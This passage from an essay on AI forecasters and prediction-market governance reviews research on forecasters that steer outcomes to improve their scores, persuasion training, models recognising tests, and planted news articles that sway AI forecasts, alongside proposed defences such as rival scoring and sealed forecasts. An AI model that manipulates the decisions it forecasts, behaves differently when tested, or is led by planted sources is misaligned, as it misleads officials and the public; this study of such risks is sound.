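*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when a learning program would act on an incentive to influence what it predicts. The program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best forecasts were zero. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for one number, the other would vary less in the next round and be easier to predict.

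Ordinary training produced programs that forecast zero. When researchers then trained several programs side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many of the programs learned to push the forecast above 0.5. In a simulation of news recommendations, the same kind of selection led to programs that changed users' interests faster and further. The error measure was the same throughout. Selection among the programs was enough to produce these effects, because it favoured those whose earlier forecasts had made later ones easier.

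A ministry that renews contracts by track record would be running a selection of this kind, even if no supplier intended any harm. In the recession example, one supplier might always give the correct 67% and another always announce 100%. If each supplied the official forecast for 100 such events, the second would have the better average score about 70% of the time. With 1,000 events each, that rises to about 95%.

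Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* lists selection by economic competition as one way AI forecasters could come to steer the outcomes they predict. A system might also search possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Or it might learn from historical data to aim for accuracy by any means, and start using its influence once it has some.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained small language models by rewarding them for changing another model's beliefs. The trained models became much more persuasive, even to models that were not used in training, but were still less persuasive than the leading systems. So language models can learn to steer an audience if developers reward them for it, but the experiment did not test forecasters or human audiences.

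There seems to be no published case of a working AI forecaster that skewed its answers to change an outcome, but this is limited reassurance because few have had enough influence to make it worthwhile. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, suggests a test. Researchers would tell a model that they will do whatever it predicts, ask which experiment they will run next, and see whether it favours simple experiments with predictable results. They would then repeat the question after saying that they will ignore the answer. A finance ministry could run the same test with bills instead of experiments. The result would mean less if the model recognised the test, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, cites evidence that some models can now recognise tests.

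### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested rewarding an AI only for predictions that can't affect anything. A government could do this by choosing at random, after each forecast is made, whether to seal it or show it to officials. The developers would later score only the sealed forecasts, which nobody had read, so the system would have nothing to gain from influencing its readers.

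The drawback is that the system learns to predict what would happen if its forecast were not published. Suppose the chance of recession is 50% with no announcement but 60% if officials publish a forecast of 50%. The system will answer 50%, which will be too low once published. Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer knows that its premise is false.

The method therefore suits forecasts that ministers keep to themselves and warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. It also means that officials don't see the forecast in any case used for training. They could accept that for thousands of small questions about local projects, but a national stimulus bill is too rare and too important to decide without the forecast.

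*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the standard model of forecasting. Ordinary proper scores still fail to deter manipulation in this model, but a simple class of alternative scores deters it. A ministry would need a way to carry out such audits, and it could seldom establish what would have happened if it had published a different forecast.

### Forecasters scored against each other

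If a government asks for a forecast of each option, the forecaster doesn't have to predict how the government will react to the forecast. But a single AI forecaster, like an expert adviser, could still score better on accuracy by steering the government towards a bill whose result is easier to predict. Unlike in a market, there would be no other traders to correct its forecasts.

The list of options can also be very long, because each option must be a definite action, such as providing an exact number of emergency beds. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search such a list by comparing one half with the other, keeping the better half and repeating. With 1,024 possible numbers of beds, this takes ten comparisons.

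Hudson's main proposal is to score each forecaster by its own score minus its rival's, which removes the reason to steer the outcome. In the recession example, suppose the government publishes the average of two forecasts. If both systems say 67%, the average is correct and the two score equally. If one switches to 100%, the average rises to 83% and the true chance of recession to 73%. The exaggerator's expected penalty is then 0.267, compared with 0.200 for its rival. Exaggeration still makes the recession easier to predict, but that helps both systems equally, and the rival's forecast is closer to the true chance.

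Hudson proves that no other symmetric scoring rule can guarantee honesty about the best option when the decision maker always picks it. An ordinary accuracy reward is therefore unlikely to provide this guarantee by accident. The guarantee doesn't fully cover the options the government rejects.

Hudson also ran a small experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes. In a setting designed to reward influence, models trained only for accuracy learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained against a rival became more accurate both for the chosen action and overall. Competition also undid manipulation that models had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate when the two rival forecasts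 differed. Nobody has shown these effects in a system that forecasts real policies.

Competition doesn't favor one self-fulfilling forecast over another. If both systems give the bank a 95% chance of failing, both are right and neither scores higher. Two systems that share a mistaken belief would also score equally, so competition wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Training that ignores the effects of forecasts

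Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" whose training is meant to give it no incentive to influence what it predicts. It learns from a fixed set of data and gets no reward, direct or indirect, for what happens after someone uses its forecasts. They call this training consequence-invariant. The system might predict that a warning would frighten investors, but training would not have rewarded it for frightening them.

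Its training data would also distinguish facts from claims. An article that predicts a recession would enter the data as a statement that its author predicted one on a certain date, and the system would have to explain why the author wrote it. Separate, inspectable code would withhold an answer if the predicted chance of harm were too high.

The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, such training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training favours those errors over others. The argument is still theoretical, and the paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished method. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it assumes that nobody has selected the data to mislead the system.

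A government would find the central condition hard to keep. It would break the condition if it retrained the system on the results of the system's published forecasts, or used those results to choose next year's supplier. Officials would have to judge suppliers on sealed forecasts, or on events that the forecasts couldn't affect, such as foreign elections. They would then know less about how the system performs on the decisions they bought it for.

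### Planted news

The remedies so far deal with the forecaster's own incentives, but outsiders also have reasons to change its answers. If the system searches the web, they can do so without having access to it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that a single false news article could change the forecasts of AI systems. Large commercial systems were no safer, and their searches picked up the false article in about 90% of runs.

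When the researchers gave a system two false articles that argued for opposite conclusions, it noted the conflict in its written explanation but still gave a confident forecast in one direction. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) finds that adding articles that seem to support each other can make forecasts less accurate. The Financial Times's *Is the world becoming more predictable?* describes a real-world practice called "LLM grooming", in which powerful interests plant material to distort what language models learn.

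The strongest combination of defences tested in *One Fabrication Is Enough* discarded two-fifths of the genuine news and made 48 language model calls to the plain system's one. A larger attack still defeated it. The combination also relied on control over the collection of articles, which a system searching the open web doesn't have.

A construction firm that manipulates a betting market risks its own money, and other traders can profit by correcting the price. The same firm could plant an article to sway an AI forecaster for very little money, and nobody would earn anything by exposing it. A ministry could reward people for exposing such articles by publishing the sources behind each forecast and paying a bounty to anyone who finds a false one. It could also rerun the forecast with each source left out in turn, and investigate any article whose removal changes the result by more than a few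 percentage points.

### Bills written for a known model

People also adapt to a model by changing the data it uses. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants knew how its model scored them. Applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines, which improved their scores but not their ability to repay. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that such changes can leave a credit model useless.

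Lobbyists and ministers could test many wordings of a bill and choose the one with the best forecast. Congress already writes tax cuts to fit the Congressional Budget Office's method, but an AI forecaster is much easier to consult. At $8 a forecast, testing 1,000 wordings would cost $8,000. If every version describes the same policy but the differences in wording shift the forecast at random, typically by 2 points, the best of the 1,000 forecasts will be about 6.5 points better than the average. An official who ran the system many times on one text and published only the best forecast would get a similar result.

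In the lending simulation, repeated retraining produced a stable model as long as applicants could change their details only slightly. A lender sees thousands of applicants a year, so it can quickly learn how they game its model. A legislature passes far fewer major bills and may wait years for the results, and by then drafters will be tailoring bills to a newer model. The legislature would do better to have another system, unknown to the drafters, forecast the final text.

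### Many users of one model

A second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, even though three different companies built them. Shared training data and similar training methods could explain this. Some of the answers may also have been in the training data.

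The figure probably exaggerates the problem. The study defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so chance in the outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave 70% to an event that didn't happen would have identical errors, though neither made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that measured agreement depends on the baseline, since models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem more alike than they are.

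According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one AI model forecast only about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters would. A market among the ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. If most traders in a decision market took their estimates from the same AI, the price would largely repeat that AI's forecast, so a government that consulted both would be mistaken to treat the price as confirmation.

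Each user may still be right to choose the most accurate system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared method can look best to every decision maker and still leave society worse off, because it fails for all of them at once. If five ministries used independent systems that each gave seriously bad advice 10% of the time, all five would get bad advice together in one of every 100,000 decisions, compared with one in ten if they shared a single system.

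A system also has more influence when more groups use it. For example, ministries, banks, firms and households might each move the chance of recession by 0.1 points for every point in the forecast they read. If each group used a different system, each system's best-scoring forecast would be wrong by at most 5 points. If they all used the same system, its influence would be 0.4, and the error could reach 20 points, as in the first example. If enough users reacted strongly, the total could exceed 1, and retraining might then never converge.

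### Who controls the forecaster

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) observes that people often make predictions in order to shape the future. Harford isn't reassured by the prospect of accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. A developer with money at stake in a decision could train a preference into the system. If the preference affected only a few questions, such as those on AI regulation, a good average score would hide it.

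Officials have simpler ways to seek a convenient forecast, since they can choose the instructions, the permitted sources and when they ask. The record of eurozone budget forecasts suggests that some would do this. No comparable record exists for AI forecasts, but a minister who wanted a convenient number might find it easier to defend one from a system the public believed to be neutral.

Checks on developers and officials tend to make it easier for drafters to manipulate the forecast. If outsiders can run the same model on the same sources, they can catch a minister who altered the instructions, but lobbyists can use that access to test a thousand wordings of a bill. A government could partly avoid this problem by fixing the model, instructions and sources before anyone submitted a bill, and publishing a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. After forecasting the final text,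 it would release everything so that outsiders could repeat the forecast. Lobbyists could then test wordings on the released model, so the government would need a different model for the next bill, with errors that were not largely the same.

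## Measured welfare, accountability and how far to rely on a forecast

Even without manipulation, a market or AI system can forecast only the outcome that the government asks about. Under futarchy, that outcome is the welfare measure *W*, which voters choose through their representatives. Hanson thinks this is workable because people can already "tell rich happy nations from poor miserable ones". He notes that people in Sweden are on average more satisfied with their lives than people in Ethiopia, even if nobody could advise a particular Ethiopian on what to eat for lunch. But most bills change a country by far less than the difference between Sweden and Ethiopia, so a measure that ranks those countries correctly could still rank bills wrongly.

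### Whether values can be separated from beliefs

The economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, objected in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007) that values and beliefs can't be separated so easily. People often find out how much they value something only when they learn what they would have to give up for it. A voter might want clean air to count heavily in *W*, for example, until learning that this would close the local steelworks. Formal work on the problem mostly assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. Monroe and Waggoner require participants in their voting and forecasting scheme to know their own values before receiving any information, and leave open the case in which participants do not.

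Hanson replied that he had never said the separation was easy. In his paper, legislators begin with a simple measure such as GDP and then consider amendments. Supporters of an amendment point to choices it would improve, and opponents point to choices it would make worse. This lets voters see what their values would lead to. But legislators then need forecasts to choose the measure, so whoever supplies those forecasts would influence the vote on values.

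Some values concern actions rather than results. Many people think torture is wrong whatever it achieves, and Hanson would allow *W* to include a large penalty for each violation of a basic right. But a legislature could use the same device to enact any policy it liked. If *W* rose sharply whenever someone built a particular road, traders would have to agree that building the road raised welfare. Hanson would have courts strike out terms that are really policies. That would be simple for the road but much harder for a term on child labour, which people oppose both because it is wrong and because it keeps children out of school. He adds that if the courts failed, the result would at worst be something like ordinary democracy.

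Small groups could also settle these questions without much public attention. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that in blockchain organisations, a few parties might determine the values built into a futarchy decision, even if members approve it in a routine vote.

Hanson sees a different weakness as the most serious. In a podcast interview, *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (Clearer Thinking, 2023), he said that futarchy "makes hypocrisy harder". Voters like politicians who condemn prostitution, but may not want the police to do much about it. If the legislature gave prostitution a large negative weight in *W*, the market's forecasts would lead to harsh enforcement, and voters might then turn against the whole system.

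### When the measure becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. GDP counts paid childcare but not the care that parents give their own children. If two neighbours paid each other to swap childcare, GDP would rise although the children received no more care. A bill that subsidised such swaps could win in a market on GDP because traders correctly forecast that it would raise GDP.

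A crude measure can still be useful. Suppose that a bill's measured effect is its real effect plus an error, and that both vary independently around zero in a bell curve. If σᵣ and σₑ are their standard deviations, the real effect to expect is

measured effect × σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σₑ²).

When errors vary as much as real effects, a bill that raises measured *W* by 0.02 raises real welfare by 0.01 on average. When errors vary three times as much, the average gain is only 0.002, though still positive. The calculation fails if drafters search for bills with large errors, as the childcare bill's sponsors would. The errors then no longer average zero, and the real effect may be negative.

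Hanson accepts that traders would approve policies that raise the error in measured welfare as well as policies that raise welfare itself. He answers that businesses face the same problem when they set targets for salespeople and plant managers, and usually keep it under control. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, a reply to the writer Sunil Suri, he adds that people already game votes, the measure that democracy uses.

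The comparison with votes is only partly right. Voters can punish a government for something nobody thought to list in advance, but a welfare formula excludes such things until somebody amends it. Hanson proposes a veto based on how the legislature will define welfare a year later, but this would stop only some of the bad bills that come up before the formula is amended.

*W* could also favour whatever is easy to count. Teachers who are paid by test scores, for example, may neglect everything else. Hanson argues that this happens because teachers dislike risky pay and can shift their effort unseen, and that neither applies much to traders. A government could therefore include in *W* things that it can measure only roughly. He suggests having several independent commissions rank the beauty and comfort of city centres around the world, and counting the median ranking towards *W*. This is a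 good answer to random error, which traders can average out, but it is less convincing for systematic error, because the agencies and contractors who carry out a policy can shift their effort just as teachers do.

### Effects after the bets are settled

Traders have no reason to consider effects that come after their contracts pay out. To settle bets on a measure that covers the whole future, Hanson suggests defining each year's total welfare as a combination of that year's welfare and the next year's official total, which in turn includes the total for the year after. Contracts could then pay out each year while still depending on expectations about later years.

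This makes today's prices depend on what future legislatures will value. If traders expect the next generation to care less about forests, they will put a lower price on a policy that protects forests. Prices also depend heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, harm a century from now counts for about 5% of the same harm today, and at 1% it counts for 37%. Choosing between these rates could decide most of a country's climate policy.

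In the interview, Hanson mentioned a measure that would avoid the calculation. If people could buy and sell citizenship, its price would reflect the country's long-term prospects, much as a token's price does for a blockchain organisation. But the price would show what buyers would pay to join, which may have little to do with the welfare of citizens who can't afford to leave.

No contract can pay out after a catastrophe that destroys the market. Hanson suggests that *W* could include later estimates of how likely such disasters had been, even if none occurred. Officials or experts would have to make those estimates, so on this question traders would be predicting expert opinion. He also argues that any method of choosing policies has to estimate long-term effects somehow, and that critics haven't shown that markets would do worse. That is fair, but most of the evidence for markets comes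 from questions that resolved within months, so it doesn't show that markets estimate long-term effects better than other methods.

### Traders with more money

People with more money can place larger bets. In a simple model that Wolfers and Zitzewitz have studied, where traders become more cautious as their stakes grow relative to their wealth, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. Suppose the richest tenth of traders own 70% of the money. They put the chance of low unemployment at 64% if a tax cut for high earners passes, and everyone else puts it at 58%. The price will be

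0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 58% = 62.2%.

If all traders counted equally, the estimated chance with the tax cut would be 58.6%. If everyone agrees that the chance without the tax cut is 60%, the bill passes when it would have failed under equal weighting, even though no trader is lying or trying to manipulate the price.

Hanson replies that the rich would have no more say over values than they have now. He argues that rich people who bet on mistaken beliefs would lose money to people who knew better, and that a country that still disliked the influence of the rich could tax them more or limit their bets. He also points out that wealthy and educated people already dominate lobbying, the media and research institutes, and sees no reason to expect futarchy to give them more influence.

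The argument about losses is weaker for welfare contracts than for horse races. Most rich people make their money elsewhere, and it might take decades of bets on national policy to show that their political beliefs were wrong. Limits on stakes seem more promising. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites evidence that the exchange PredictIt kept accurate prices and broad participation under tight limits. But limits also restrict the traders who would correct a manipulated price, and a manipulator may be more willing than those traders to evade them through other people's accounts.

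### A policy worth 0.01% of GDP

A bill that raised US GDP by 0.01% would add about $3 billion a year, enough to justify careful analysis. The White House's *Economic Assumptions* (2026) compares forecasts since 2002 with actual growth. For average annual growth over two years, the typical error was 1.1 percentage points for the CBO, 1.2 for a panel of private forecasters and 1.5 for the government itself. With an error of 1.1 points a year, the forecast level of GDP is off by about 2.2% after two years, which is 220 times the effect of the bill.

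The comparison can still be useful, because most of the uncertainty, such as whether there will be a recession, affects both conditional forecasts and cancels out when the government subtracts one from the other. If *W* is proportional to GDP and stands at 0.60000 without the bill, the market only has to price it at 0.60006 with the bill.

Traders have little reason to be that precise. Someone who bought $1 million of contracts at 0.60000 would expect to gain $100, while an ordinary forecasting error would change the contracts' value by about $22,000. The trader could offset most of that risk with other bets on GDP, but would still tie up $1 million to make $100. Decision selection bias could also easily hide the effect. If the bill's passage made traders think a recession was one percentage point more likely, and a recession would cut GDP by 2%, they would lower their forecast by twice what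 the bill adds.

GDP, the figure that settles the bets, is also imprecise. According to *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (White House, 2026), American GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025. Gross domestic income, which should give the same total by adding up incomes, grew at an annual rate of 1%. The gap is 0.4% of that quarter's output, or 40 times the effect of the bill.

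The government also could not learn from experience whether such forecasts were right. To detect a 0.01% effect against a typical error of 2.2%, it would need to compare roughly 760,000 passed bills with 760,000 rejected ones.

Hanson's answer is to combine small decisions. He requires a gap at least twice the difference between buying and selling offers, so if that difference were a tenth of a cent, 34 bills like this one would have to be combined. Similarly, the market could approve a general rule for building stadiums instead of judging each one. The rule could also set up a separate market for each stadium, with a narrower measure such as regional welfare or the stadium's profits. A narrower measure makes the effects large enough to see, but a profitable stadium may still be bad for its neighbours, and every such measure gives people another target to game.

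### Reasons and responsibility

Even if acting on a forecast would improve *W*, the government might not have the right to do so. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not give people the right to rule. In his view, political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and they may reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Futarchy partly avoids this objection because it names no experts, and traders have power only because an elected body adopted the rule. But citizens could reasonably deny that winning bets is a good test of political knowledge.

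Another philosopher, Thomas Christiano, defends a division of labour close to Hanson's, in which citizens choose society's aims and leave the means to politicians and experts. He adds that citizens need a way to tell whether the experts are pursuing those aims. A price gives them very little evidence of this. Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Prediction Laundering*, studied how 27 people interpreted the exchange Polymarket. They concluded that the single percentage it displays hides the influence of large traders, the bets people make as insurance, and how unsure many participants are.

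John Danaher makes a similar argument about automated decisions in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He worries that public decisions lose legitimacy when citizens can't understand or take part in how they are made, even if the results are good. Courts have taken this concern seriously when a decision singles someone out. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that the city's schools had violated their right to due process. The schools used scores from secret software to decide whom to dismiss, and the teachers could not check the scores.

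A national stimulus bill differs from the Houston case because legislatures don't usually have to justify general laws to each person they affect. Closing a particular hospital is more like the Houston case, and its patients could fairly ask for more than a market price as a justification. Unlike a market, an AI forecaster can write an explanation, but the explanation may not show what produced the forecast. For example, one system noted that two planted articles contradicted each other and still gave a confident answer.

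Defenders can reply that present governments are hardly transparent. Few citizens could follow the models that finance ministries use, and legislators don't have to explain their votes. Hanson said in the interview that unelected specialists in government agencies already decide how to carry out most policies. His paper cites case studies in which governments consulted academics mainly to lend authority to decisions they had already made. A market with public rules and prices might be more transparent.

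The reply shows that opacity is not unique to futarchy. But a parliamentary committee can summon the ministry's economists, ask what they assumed and demand their calculations, and it can't do this with thousands of anonymous traders. A government could require whoever proposes a bill to publish the case for it and answer questions, although the traders may have supported the bill for other reasons.

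It is also harder to say who is responsible if the policy fails. The legislature defined *W*, someone else proposed the bill, and traders set the price. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems to answer for it. Traders who were wrong lose money, but this doesn't compensate people the policy put out of work.

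Voters may not be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong. President Trump's economic advisers projected growth of about 4% a year from 2025 to 2028, but actual growth was about 2.5% in the first fiscal year and 2.2% in the second. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a research group, reports these figures in its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. It cautions that they don't necessarily show whether the advisers misjudged the effect of particular laws, because much else changed too. The same uncertainty protects ministers today, but they are still accountable because voters can remove them without proving what caused the bad result.

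Cowen also stresses that democracy helps maintain public morale and cohesion, apart from how well it finds good policies. Hanson agrees that government has such functions. People who lose a vote can hope to win the next one by persuading their fellow citizens, and it is unclear whether they would accept a loss as readily if a market price had decided it.

### Advice, veto and binding rule

These problems matter more as a forecast gains power over the decision:

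| | Advice | Veto | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy needed | Enough to improve on what officials already know | Enough to block more harm than good | Enough to sort all proposals without other checks |
| Causal validity | At risk from officials' private information | Better if the market opens after the vote | Good for the chosen option at the close, weaker for the rejected one |
| Gain from manipulation | A somewhat better chance of the preferred decision | The power to block a bill, or to save one from being blocked | The decision itself |
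| Who answers for the result | The minister who decides | The legislature, for bills that take effect | Those who chose the measure and the rule |

Suppose a legislature passes 100 bills, 70 good and 30 harmful, and each harmful bill does as much harm as each good one does good. A forecaster that judges each bill correctly 80% of the time would veto 24 harmful bills and 14 good ones, a net gain of 10. A forecaster that is right 60% of the time would veto 18 harmful bills and 28 good ones, a net loss of 10. The veto breaks even at 70% accuracy, which is the share of the legislature's bills that do good. A less accurate forecaster could still help if its veto applied only to clear cases. If it blocked six harmful bills and one good one, for example, the net gain would be five.

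A binding rule needs much more accuracy if anyone can propose a bill. Of 1,000 proposals, perhaps only 100 would do good. A forecaster that was right 80% of the time would approve 80 of these along with 180 harmful ones. It would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do more good than harm. Hanson's $100,000 fee would discourage many hopeless proposals, but it would be less of an obstacle to a firm that stood to earn $10 million from a bill that would harm the country.

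Such a firm also has more reason to manipulate a binding price. If pushing up an advisory price raised the chance of approval by ten percentage points, the manipulation would be worth up to $1 million. If the price determined the decision, the manipulation could be worth the full $10 million. If the price could only veto a bill, the firm would also need to win over the legislature, but a competitor could pay to manipulate the price and block a good bill.

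Giving officials discretion reduces these dangers but brings back decision selection bias, unless the market opens after they have decided, as a veto market can. Letting ministers override the veto would make it clear who is responsible, but traders would again have to consider what an override revealed. If ministers had to publish their evidence and let trading resume before overriding, traders could take that evidence into account.

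Treating a forecast as advice keeps responsibility clearest, but ministers can ignore it. When the CBO cut its growth forecast in September 2025, partly because of the president's policies, a White House spokesperson said those policies would "prove the forecasters wrong" (Fortune, 2025).

The opposite danger is that officials stop using their own judgement. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that judges could consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It is hard to check whether a judge has obeyed such a rule. A government could make checking easier for policy forecasts by having ministers record their own estimate and preferred option before they see the forecast. If they then changed their minds every time the forecast disagreed with them, they would in effect be treating it as binding.
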